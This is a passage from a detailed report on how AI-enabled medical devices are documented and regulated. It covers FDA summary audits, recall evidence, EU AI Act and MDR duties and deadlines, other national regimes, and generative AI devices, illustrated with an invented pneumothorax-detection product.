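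European audits therefore rely on what companies choose to publish. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined 14 radiology products certified in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, and looked for answers to 55 questions about their purpose, development, ethics, testing and limits. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. All 14 had a public description of their inputs and outputs, and seven had a summary of the method. Companies disclosed where the training data came from for only five products, and explained how people had annotated the data for three.

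Vara scored highest and SenseCare Lung lowest. The four products without a scientific publication had the lowest scores, so the score partly measures whether a company publishes papers. The scores aren't comparable with the American ones, because the questions were different and the researchers weren't limited to one short regulatory document per product.

An earlier European study, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), covered 100 products on the market. Only 36 had peer-reviewed evidence of their performance, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023). Lin and colleagues found papers for a similar share of American devices, 39.4%. Europe mostly lacks the regulator's summaries that are the only public evidence for many American devices.

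### What a missing item proves

The public summary for Viz HCM omits the model description that Viz.ai gave the FDA, so an auditor would have to mark the description as missing. The audits measure what companies and the FDA publish, so any conclusion about what companies tested requires further evidence.

Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute think that critics often confuse what a summary reports with what testing was done. Carey reports their view in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* that the FDA in practice expects test data from several clinical sites that had no part in training the model. If so, many of the 81.6% of summaries that don't give a number of sites cover devices that were tested at several. Diab and Lotter also suspect that nearly all AI devices that measure something in an image were tested on clinical data, even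 when the summary doesn't mention it. Their preprint, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, refers to "unwritten rules" that they learned while developing cleared devices. That experience gives them knowledge most auditors lack, but outsiders can't check it, and unwritten rules are hard to enforce.

Windecker and colleagues found that the public documents for 24.1% of devices stated that the company had done no clinical study, while those for another 19.9% didn't specify whether it had. Only the 24.1% is direct evidence that no study was done, and even that figure may be too high if some companies don't consider a test on stored images a clinical study.

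The route to market also affects what the public sees. Lin and colleagues found no safety assessment results in 72.8% of 510(k) summaries, compared with 45.0% of De Novo summaries. This may be because a De Novo request needs more evidence, or because the FDA, rather than the company, writes the De Novo summary. The sample included only 20 De Novo devices. Lotter told Carey that transparency declines further as companies modify a device and file new 510(k)s. Audits that treat each clearance separately, as Lin and colleagues did, may therefore miss a device's main study if it is in the summary of an earlier version.

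None of this helps a hospital choose a product, and Diab and Lotter accept that more information should be public. They propose a mandatory checklist for reporting validation in 510(k) summaries and a performance database run by a third party.

### Different checklists, different answers

Li and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries. By 2025, more than half mentioned testing at two or more sites. Salih and colleagues found evidence of universality in only 174 of 1,105 summaries (16%), although their definition was broader and included external datasets and different equipment. The studies cover different periods, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in their results.

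The keyword search is a likely cause, because the published list of terms includes "universality" and "generalisability" but not "site" or "multicenter". If the program used the British spelling of "generalisability", it would seldom have found a match in an American document. The researchers reviewed some summaries without keywords by hand, but they probably still missed many multi-site studies. When Li and colleagues tried simple phrase matching for the same item, it agreed with human readers 72% of the time, compared with 94% for the language model.

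Counts of scientific papers differ even more. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports published papers for 12 devices. Lin and colleagues found papers for 272 of 691 devices because they searched for product and manufacturer names, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for papers linked to trial registration numbers on the FDA's 510(k) pages. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only 34 devices with registered trials, while Windecker and colleagues counted 53 prospective studies in an earlier and smaller set of devices. Companies don't register every study, so the figure of three devices tested on patient outcomes is best read as a minimum. Still, few devices have such evidence on any count, and Lin and colleagues also found patient outcomes for only three devices in the 691 summaries.

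Disclosure rates also depend on what each study counts. Windecker and colleagues found information by age more than twice as often as Lin and colleagues, who counted only separate performance results for each group. Some items don't apply to every device. Software that removes noise from a scan has no sensitivity in the ordinary sense, so a manufacturer that omits it from the summary isn't hiding anything. A fairer audit would first sort the devices by function, then count how many summaries for devices that detect disease include the rate of missed cases.

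A checklist can also overstate disclosure. An auditor might well credit the Bunkerhill summary with a subgroup analysis by race and ethnicity, although the summary gives no figures for those subgroups. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that summaries can be full of technical detail and still give readers few ways to judge fairness.

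### Has disclosure improved?

Lin and colleagues compared devices authorized before 2021 with those authorized from 2021 to July 2023.

| Item | Before 2021 | 2021 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance for different groups of patients | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Test or validation data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
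| A related peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

After the 2021 principles on good machine learning practice, the ACTR score rose by 0.88 points on a 17-point scale (95% interval, 0.54 to 1.23), a real but small gain. Most items improved, but reporting of safety assessments fell by almost two-thirds. The number of papers also fell, which is less worrying because researchers had less time to publish on the newer devices.

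Reporting of race and ethnicity has also grown. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 devices in which 3.6% of summaries reported it, compared with 15.5% for 2024. Over the period that Li and colleagues studied, the share of summaries mentioning multi-site testing rose from 20% to more than 50%, while the share mentioning prospective testing stayed near 10%. Errors by the language model can't explain the rise in multi-site testing. In a check against 130 human-annotated summaries, it recognized 90% of multi-site studies and wrongly identified 15% of the other summaries as multi-site. If those rates held throughout, the true share would have risen from about 7% to about 47%, a larger increase than the raw figures show.

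Among the summaries that Salih and colleagues analyzed, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. They concluded that overall disclosure had not meaningfully improved, because the odds of a summary covering at least three principles rose by a factor of only 1.02 a year. But the interval around that estimate, 0.88 to 1.19, is too wide to rule out a substantial change, since it is compatible with the odds falling by 40% or doubling over four years.

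The cause of the changes is even harder to establish. The 2021 principles applied to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, and the mix of products was also changing. Lin and colleagues counted all of 2021 as "after", although the principles appeared only in October. Companies may have responded to the principles, to reviewers' questions or to earlier criticism from researchers. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026), a review of published studies of radiology products, found no link between how long a product had been on the market and whether studies reported demographics.

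The effect of the January 2025 draft guidance is unknown. Fairness reporting was highest in 2025, but it was already rising before the draft, and evidence on universality fell sharply that year from 45.5% in 2024. Many devices authorized in 2025 must have entered review before the draft came out or soon after, because a 510(k) review can take most of a year. A useful test would compare submissions by filing date and include devices filed well into 2026.

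### Poor disclosure and recalls

Devices with sparse summaries appear at first to fail more often, as they might if sparse summaries reflected limited testing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval, 1.6 to 4.7). The researchers adjusted for medical specialty, whether the manufacturer was publicly traded, and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020, but not for whether the product included hardware.

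*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* gives recall rates both by clinical evidence and by product type.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study, stated explicitly | 218 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

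A scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for reasons unrelated to the AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a cracked probe handle, a faulty locking mechanism and noise loud enough to damage hearing. If the summaries for such machines also include less information about clinical testing of the AI, missing evidence will appear to predict recalls even if it has no effect on them.

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices with no clinical study as for those with one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other factors, most of that gap disappeared. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% when the summary didn't specify. The uncertainty in each estimate is far larger than the differences between them.

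The adjusted figures could be too low, however, because the model also adjusted for safety reports made after release. If poor testing leads to malfunctions, which lead to reports and then to a recall, adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect of poor testing.

Li and colleagues looked at adverse event reports instead of recalls. At any given time, devices whose summaries mentioned clinical testing were 57% less likely to get their first report (hazard ratio 0.43, 95% interval 0.24 to 0.75). But the association was almost as strong for hardware problems (0.48) as for software problems (0.39). Testing a model on patients' records is unlikely to prevent hardware failures, so at least part of the association probably comes from other differences between the products. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

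These studies don't support the claim that poor disclosure or a lack of clinical testing causes recalls, but they don't rule it out. A stronger study would compare software-only products of the same type and age, using the test results in the confidential files instead of the summaries. It would also measure a better outcome than recalls, such as the share of patients with the disease whom each product missed in ordinary use.

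## Filing in Europe, the United Kingdom, Canada and Asia

Suppose the company behind the invented pneumothorax software has a complete US file and wants to sell in other countries. It can reuse its data, accuracy study, risk analysis and model description. What it must add depends on who reviews the file and how each regulator treats later changes.

| Market | Who reviews the file | Main additions to a US file |
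|---|---|---|
| European Union | A notified body, an independent organization that a national authority designates to assess products | A clinical evaluation and a checklist against EU safety requirements; from August 2028, the documents the AI Act requires |
| Great Britain | An approved body, the British equivalent; nobody for most devices in the lowest class | Registration, a local representative and a monitoring plan; a clinical safety case for public hospitals in England |
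| Canada | Health Canada | A certificate from an international audit program, and evidence that the data suit Canadian patients |
| Japan | The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency | A Japanese application and, if the company wants one, a change plan in Japan's own format |
| China | The National Medical Products Administration | A report on the algorithm, and a statistical test after each retraining |
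| South Korea | The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | Extra evidence if the device uses generative AI |

### The European device file

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers nearly all devices other than laboratory tests, which have their own regulation. Both regulations require technical documentation that describes the device, its design and manufacture, its risks, its testing and its labeling. A separate part of the documentation covers monitoring after release. The company must also show how the device meets each general safety and performance requirement, or explain why a requirement doesn't apply.

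Clinical evidence is the weakest part of a 510(k) file for EU purposes, because the file relies on substantial equivalence to a predicate, a test the EU does not use. In the EU, a company can use another product's clinical data only if the two products are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent and it has enough access to the data to prove it. Otherwise it needs its own clinical evaluation, which for software has three parts. Here, they would show that the signs on the X-ray indicate a collapsed lung, that the software processes images reliably, and that its flags are accurate in the intended patients. The accuracy study prepared for the FDA should cover most of the last two.

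The device's class determines how closely the notified body checks the technical documentation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but the radiologist still reads every image, so the company and its notified body could reasonably disagree about the class and should settle it early. In classes IIa and IIb, the notified body examines the documentation for a sample of the company's devices, while in class III it examines the documentation for every device.

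### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act is a general law that also covers hiring software and credit scoring. It treats an AI-enabled device as "high-risk" if the AI is the device itself, or a safety component of it, and the device needs a notified body. On June 19, 2025, the European Commission announced *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a joint set of questions and answers on how the Act and the device regulations fit together. Most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk, according to OpenRegulatory's commentary on the guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), but the label doesn't change their device class. A model that a hospital builds for its own patients under the exemption described earlier has no notified body, so it should fall outside the high-risk category.

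In 2026, the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves convenience or efficiency and whose failure would not endanger anyone. The change may help the maker of a scanner that uses AI to save technicians time, but it doesn't help the pneumothorax company, because its software is the device.

The company can put everything in one set of technical documentation and use its existing quality system. The easiest way to read the act is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the recent changes in the text. The main duties compare with a US file as follows.

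| Duty under the AI Act | What the US file already has | What the pneumothorax company would add |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Model description, test results, risk file | The reasons for the main design choices, the computing resources used, the human oversight measures, and test reports that someone has dated and signed |
| Data governance | Sources, cleaning, labels, results by group | An examination of possible biases, including discrimination, and of whether the data fit the places where hospitals will use the software |
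| Logging | Perhaps nothing | An automatic record of events while the software runs |
| Instructions to deployers | Most of the labeling | Oversight measures, foreseeable misuse, computing needs, and how to collect and read the logs |
| Agreements with suppliers | Perhaps a purchase contract | Written terms on the information and technical access that each supplier will provide |

Under the AI Act, a deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. In device law, a user is any health institution, health care professional or layperson who uses a device. A hospital that uses an AI-enabled device is therefore both, while a radiologist it employs is only a user. Deployers have duties under the AI Act, such as monitoring the software and assigning competent people to oversee it, so a manual written only for radiologists would leave out information that the hospital's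 managers need.

In the AI Act's phrase "training, validation and testing data sets", validation data are the data used to tune a model. The FDA asks companies not to use "validation" in that sense. A company that copies its US text into the European file should add a short glossary, or a notified body may conclude that the tuning data are missing.

Logging is probably the largest practical addition. A useful log for this product would record the time of each X-ray, the machine, the software version, the score, whether the software raised a flag, and whether the quality check rejected the image. The company and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is a short time for finding missed cases, because the hospital in the earlier monitoring example needed almost five months to detect a serious fall in sensitivity. A six-month log would cover little more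 than one check. The company should keep its logs longer if privacy law allows.

Privacy law also makes it harder to report results by ethnic group, as the FDA expects. European data protection law gives special protection to information about health and ethnic origin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the maker of a high-risk system to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be adequate. The maker must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A company that retrains its model every year would want to repeat the same subgroup test each time, so it should decide before the first test how long it can justify keeping the data.

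The Commission must produce a simplified form for the Annex IV information, and notified bodies must accept it. The form will be open to small and medium-sized enterprises and to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. Many makers of AI devices should qualify.

### Dates after the omnibus

The omnibus is a law amending the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, three days after its publication, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. It delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the bodies that would apply them were not ready. Older summaries, such as GMP Publishing's *EU Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-Based Medical Devices*, still give August 2, 2027, as the date for medical devices. The current dates are:

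| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on meeting both laws without duplicating work |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit AI Act duties already covered by product law |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| About January 27, 2028 | End of the 18 months in which existing notified bodies can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI without a separate designation |
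| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules begin to apply to AI in medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* also gives August 2, 2028, as the date for most AI-enabled devices. Some emergency products may have less time, because the AI Act separately lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, and the rules for that list apply from December 2, 2027. The phrase more naturally describes software that decides which patient a doctor sees first, but someone could argue that it covers software that reorders X-rays in an emergency department. The omnibus specifies which assessment procedure a company follows when a product falls under both headings, but it is less clear about which date applies, so this company should ask its notified body.

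The 18-month period for notified bodies ends about six months before the rules for devices begin. A company that files in the spring of 2028 will need a notified body that has its own designation under the AI Act. Designations will use codes, and the relevant ones for this product are AIP 0111, which covers the MDR, and AIH 0204, which covers AI that processes images and video.

If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model in the EU before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The omnibus doesn't define "public authorities," so it is unclear whether this deadline applies to software sold to public hospitals, which matters a great deal in countries where the state runs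 most hospitals.

The grace period gives companies a reason not to change their models. A company that knows its software misses small collapses might delay retraining it, because retraining would bring the whole product under the AI Act. If the company expects to retrain after August 2028, it would be better to prepare the extra documents now than to choose when patients get the improvement based on that date.

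### Will the AI Act still apply to devices in 2028?

The AI Act divides product laws into two lists. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the AI requirements are supposed to come through the product's own law. On March 26, 2026, during work on the omnibus, the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move medical devices to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep parallel duties under the AI Act and medical device law, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The final text moved only machinery to Section B. It kept devices in Section A but gave them a more limited mechanism for removing duplicate duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*.

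A second bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 16, 2025), would revise both device regulations and change the lists in the AI Act. It would also relax the classification of certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Trevino thinks commentators have neglected the half that covers laboratory tests, which is relevant to makers of AI for pathology or laboratory testing.

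In June 2026, several member states supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices so that a single framework would cover them, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements into device law. Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its own negotiating position on December 8, 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The institutions still have to agree on a final text.

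The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warns that the reform would weaken safety requirements for AI and reduce independent checks. It objected similarly to the AI Act exemptions in the committee's position. Both sides have money at stake, because the TÜV-Verband's members sell such checks and the manufacturers on the other side pay for them. The disagreement is about what would replace the AI Act. For machinery, the omnibus requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into product law in time for August 2028. The device proposal would allow the Commission to do the same for devices but would not require it. If the Commission never did so, hospitals could lose the logs and the instructions on oversight, which ordinary device law covers less fully. Most of the other documentation would remain, because a notified body would want to see the data and test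 results anyway.

A company planning for 2028 may therefore face the full list of duties, a shorter list, or new requirements in device law. Good data records and a useful log will help in all three cases. The company can reasonably wait until late 2027 to format anything to match Annex IV.

### What Europe publishes

The public can still find much less information about medical devices in Europe than in the United States. The EU device database, EUDAMED, opened in stages, and since May 28, 2026, companies have had to use four of its parts, which cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance. Anyone can look up a registered device, its class and its manufacturer, but the public pages don't include the technical documentation or, for most AI software, any summary of the device's accuracy.

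The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because its public database of high-risk systems covers only the uses that the act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product doesn't have to be registered. A hospital in Lyon that wants to know the sensitivity of the pneumothorax software may learn more from the FDA's summary of the same product than from any European register.

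### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain under regulations from 2002, which follow European directives that the EU has since replaced. Northern Ireland applies the EU rules. The 2002 regulations classify devices more leniently than the current EU rules. Much software that would need a notified body in the EU is therefore in class I in Great Britain, and the manufacturer certifies it without outside review. The MHRA plans to put more software in higher classes.

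Under the MHRA's timetable, a company that already has European certification can use it to sell MDR-compliant devices on the British market until June 30, 2030. In July 2025 the agency announced that it would consult on accepting these devices indefinitely. The company must still register the device and, if it is based abroad, appoint a UK responsible person. Since June 16, 2025, it has also needed a monitoring plan that meets British rules on post-market surveillance.

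Hospitals in England ask for DCB0129 documents, which US files usually lack. This standard requires makers of health software to keep a hazard log and a clinical safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough to use, and to have a suitably trained clinician approve both. Much of the content can come from the ISO 14971 risk file.

The MHRA is testing possible new rules through its AI Airlock, a program in which companies and regulators work through difficult products before the requirements are final. The pilot ran until April 2025 with five technologies, and a second phase took on seven more. Taking part does not authorize a product for sale. The trials are useful mainly for exposing problems that a written consultation might miss, such as how to monitor a model that performs differently in each hospital, but they include too few products to show whether a rule would work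 for hundreds.

In September 2025, the agency also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework. The commission's remit covers whether the present rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as products change, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, hospitals and clinicians. A new division of responsibility could considerably change what goes into a device file. If hospitals become responsible for local testing, for example, manufacturers will have to supply the methods and thresholds for it. The commission can only advise, so companies should keep following the 2002 regulations until ministers change them.

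### Canada

Health Canada published its *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* in February 2025. It covers devices in the top three of Canada's four classes (II to IV), which need a license. The guidance is final, unlike the FDA's January 2025 draft, but manufacturers would submit much the same material under both. They should state at the start of the application that the device uses machine learning.

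Health Canada wants to know how well the data represent Canadian patients and medical practice. It also encourages companies to consider how sex, gender, ethnicity, age and other factors combine to affect results, an approach the Canadian government calls SGBA Plus. For example, a table with separate results for women and for older patients may not show that the software works badly in older women.

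Companies must also have a certificate from the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of the quality system serves several countries. A US manufacturer may already have the certificate, because the FDA can accept these audits in place of routine inspections.

Health Canada accepts predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) with much the same three parts as the FDA's. Changes made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires an application to amend the license. Canada's public license listing shows who holds a license for which device, but not how accurate the device is.

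### Japan, China and South Korea

Japan's IDATEN scheme, in place since September 2020, lets a company get a plan for future improvements approved in advance. The company then notifies the authorities when it makes each change instead of applying again. The scheme is not limited to AI, and it began more than two years before Congress added section 515C to US law.

China's 2022 review guidelines for AI devices separate changes to the algorithm, which usually need a new registration step, from retraining on additional data alone. After retraining, the company compares the new version with the registered one on the same test set. If the difference in performance is statistically significant, the change is major and the company must apply to change the registration. Otherwise, the change is minor and the company handles it through its quality system.

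That rule has a weakness, because a small test set makes a real difference harder to detect. Suppose the test has 100 patients with pneumothorax, and the retrained software misses eight whom the old version found but finds two whom the old version missed. Sensitivity has fallen by six percentage points. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about 11% of the time:

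p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

This is above the usual 5% limit, so the change would count as minor. With 600 patients and the same proportions (48 newly missed and 12 newly found), p would be far below 0.1% and the change would be major. Under the rule, a significant improvement also counts as a major change. A company that wants to protect patients, not just avoid an application, should also set a limit on how much sensitivity the new version may lose.

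In January 2025, South Korea became the first country to publish a detailed guideline on approving medical devices that use generative AI. Its Digital Medical Products Act, a separate law for medical software, took effect the same month. A company whose product classifies images, like the pneumothorax software, can mostly ignore the guideline, but should read it before designing the test if it plans to add automatically written reports.

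### What regulators have agreed on

All these regulators belong to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that tries to bring device rules closer together. In January 2025, it published ten principles of good machine learning practice, building on those that the American, Canadian and British regulators had issued in 2021. The principles most relevant to a device file are that:

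- test data should be independent of training data
- the reference standard should suit the purpose
- clinical evaluation should use data that represent the intended patients
- the assessment should look at how people and the AI perform together
- companies should monitor released models and manage the risks of retraining

The American, Canadian and British regulators also jointly published principles for change plans in October 2023. A plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and maintained throughout the product's life. The regulators followed these in 2024 with the principles on transparency covered earlier.

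These documents are not binding, and none gives a sample size or a pass mark. They still save companies work, because a well-designed test with independent data and a sound reference standard will be useful evidence in all of these markets. It therefore makes sense to design one study for all of them instead of running a new one for each. Regulators agree much less on procedure. For example, China and the United States endorse the same principle on retraining, but a retrained model can need a new application in one country and not in the other.

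### One retrained model in three markets

Suppose the pneumothorax software is on sale in the United States, the EU and Canada, where it is in class III. The company retrains it on more X-rays from the machines already listed in the labeling. The intended use and the architecture stay the same. The original version had a sensitivity of 88%. The company tests the new one on 600 patients with pneumothorax from hospitals that supplied no training data. (All the numbers are invented.)

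| Test hospitals | Patients with pneumothorax | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 450 | 410 | 91.1% | 88.1% to 93.4% |
| European Union | 100 | 91 | 91.0% | 83.8% to 95.2% |
| Canada | 50 | 45 | 90.0% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| All | 600 | 546 | 91.0% | 88.4% to 93.0% |

The acceptance criterion requires a lower limit of at least 80%. The software passes overall but would fail on the Canadian patients alone, because there are only 50 of them. Health Canada doesn't require a separate pass, but the company should explain why the American results are relevant, for instance because the X-ray machines and the severity of disease are similar. It should also report the false alarm rate for each region.

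The paperwork then depends on what each regulator agreed to beforehand.

| Market | If an authorized plan covers the retraining | If no plan covers it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No new submission; the company records the change and its test results | A new 510(k), since retraining usually affects clinical performance |
| European Union, device rules | No general exemption for planned changes; the company checks whether the notified body must review this one | The same |
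| European Union, AI Act, from August 2028 | No new assessment under the AI Act, if the first assessment included the plan | A new assessment if the change affects compliance with the act |
| Canada | No license amendment | An amendment if the change is significant, with the new test results |

In all three markets, the company updates the risk file, the instructions and the version number, and tells users what is different. It can use the same test report, risk analysis and description of the new data in each market. In the EU, it also updates the clinical evaluation because the evidence on sensitivity has changed.

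Europe is the hardest market to plan for. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that *MDCG 2025-6* discusses predetermined changes. The AI Act allows changes that a company describes in its first assessment, but these can still need review under the MDR. The company should therefore show its notified body the American plan before the first retraining and ask which changes it would want to examine. The answer may depend on the device's class and the type of certificate.

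The timing of the release could matter as much as the plan. If the company releases the retrained model in the EU in July 2028, before the high-risk rules apply, the updated design can benefit from the grace period. If it releases the model in September 2028, it has to decide whether retraining is a "significant" change to the design, and the omnibus has no example involving retraining. A rise in sensitivity of three percentage points with the same inputs and intended use might not count as significant, but the company would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on that reading without asking its notified body.

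The three markets may also end up with different versions. With authorized plans, American and Canadian hospitals could get version 1.1 in the same week, while European hospitals stay on version 1.0 until the notified body finishes its review. A European radiologist's complaint about a missed collapse would then concern a model the company has already replaced elsewhere. The company has to keep monitoring both versions and investigate whether the newer one would have caught the case. If version 1.0 has a dangerous fault, the company has to correct or restrict it under the rules on safety problems, without waiting for the paperwork on 1.1.

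## Documenting devices that use generative AI

The pneumothorax software can only flag an X-ray or leave it unflagged, whereas a generative model produces new content, such as text or images. Suppose a company builds a program that helps nurses answer patients' messages. A patient describes a symptom, the program asks a few questions, and then it drafts advice to go to the emergency department, see a doctor that day, book an appointment or treat the problem at home. A nurse checks every draft before sending it.

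The company can't list everything the program might write. Even if each message contained only 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has a fever, there would be more than a million combinations, and patients can word each one in many ways. A draft can also be partly right. It might correctly send someone to the emergency department but recommend a painkiller that the patient is allergic to. Sensitivity and specificity can't describe such a draft because they count each answer as either right or wrong.

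The same message can also get different answers, because generative models usually choose their words partly at random. If the program gives dangerous advice in response to one message 5% of the time, a tester who tries that message once will probably see nothing wrong. Even if the tester tries it ten times, there is a 60% chance that every answer will be safe.

The intended use of a generative AI device is also harder to limit. Software that reads chest X-rays can reject any other image, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a sore throat may go on to ask it about stopping an antidepressant.

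Many companies build their devices on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that usually comes from another developer. The supplier can influence which questions the device refuses, how it formats answers and which version is running, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out. A supplier's update could therefore change the device without any action by the manufacturer. A PCCP is poorly suited to such changes because the manufacturer neither chooses them nor tests them before release.

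### Keeping the language model away from the decision

One way to avoid these problems is to use the generative model for the conversation and ordinary software for the medical decision. UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, seems to work this way. In June 2026, its maker announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

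Patients tell the app their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin use by voice or text. A separate part of the software calculates the insulin instruction from a plan that the patient's clinician set. If a patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The FDA cleared the product as a drug dose calculator, with an older dose calculator as its predicate, on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission.

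Public evidence on how these devices are documented is limited. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model. It lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable", so the published case for the device relies on usability studies and software documents. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the public record doesn't identify the model, its version or its prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model).

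Innolitics argues that with fixed dosing rules, the main danger is that the language model passes on the wrong facts. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the calculator will correctly work out a dose for the wrong glucose level. A good file for such a product would report how often the software recorded spoken readings correctly, by language and accent, but the decision summary has no such figure.

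The FDA also authorized a change plan under which UpDoc can add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. The summary classes this as an improvement to the interface, although a new language could affect how well the software understands patients. Every change must keep the dosing rules deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. (The summary announces six categories of change but lists only five.)

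It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as an authorized generative device. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. The department may not count a conversational layer around fixed rules as generative AI, or UpDoc's announcement may refer to a different version from the one cleared in December, a possibility Innolitics raised in June.

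Patients can already use at least one generative device that the FDA has not authorized. Innolitics describes Limbic's Unpacked as being on the US market, and MedTech Dive reports that Limbic provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Unpacked is part of an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from actual use. That data can later support a 510(k) or De Novo submission. Because Unpacked has not been authorized, patients and doctors have no public submission summary to read.

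Several other companies have a breakthrough designation, which gives them closer contact with the FDA and priority in review but does not permit them to sell their devices. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners have one for features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and the company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another for report-drafting software in late November. These companies can't avoid the problem as UpDoc did, because the text their software generates is the medical output.

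### What the FDA is considering

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19. The paper stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance, doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects in submissions, and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. Manufacturers filing now don't have to follow it, but it is useful as a list of questions a reviewer might raise.

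The FDA's discussion paper is 30 pages long and asks 26 questions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains the questions in detail, though the consultancy sells help with submissions for generative AI devices and has lobbied for some of the FDA paper's ideas.

The FDA would judge each function's risk by how independently the function acts and by how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

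| How independently it acts | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A cardiovascular risk score |
| Gives information that directs action | Urging a patient to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Preparing an order that a doctor must approve |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

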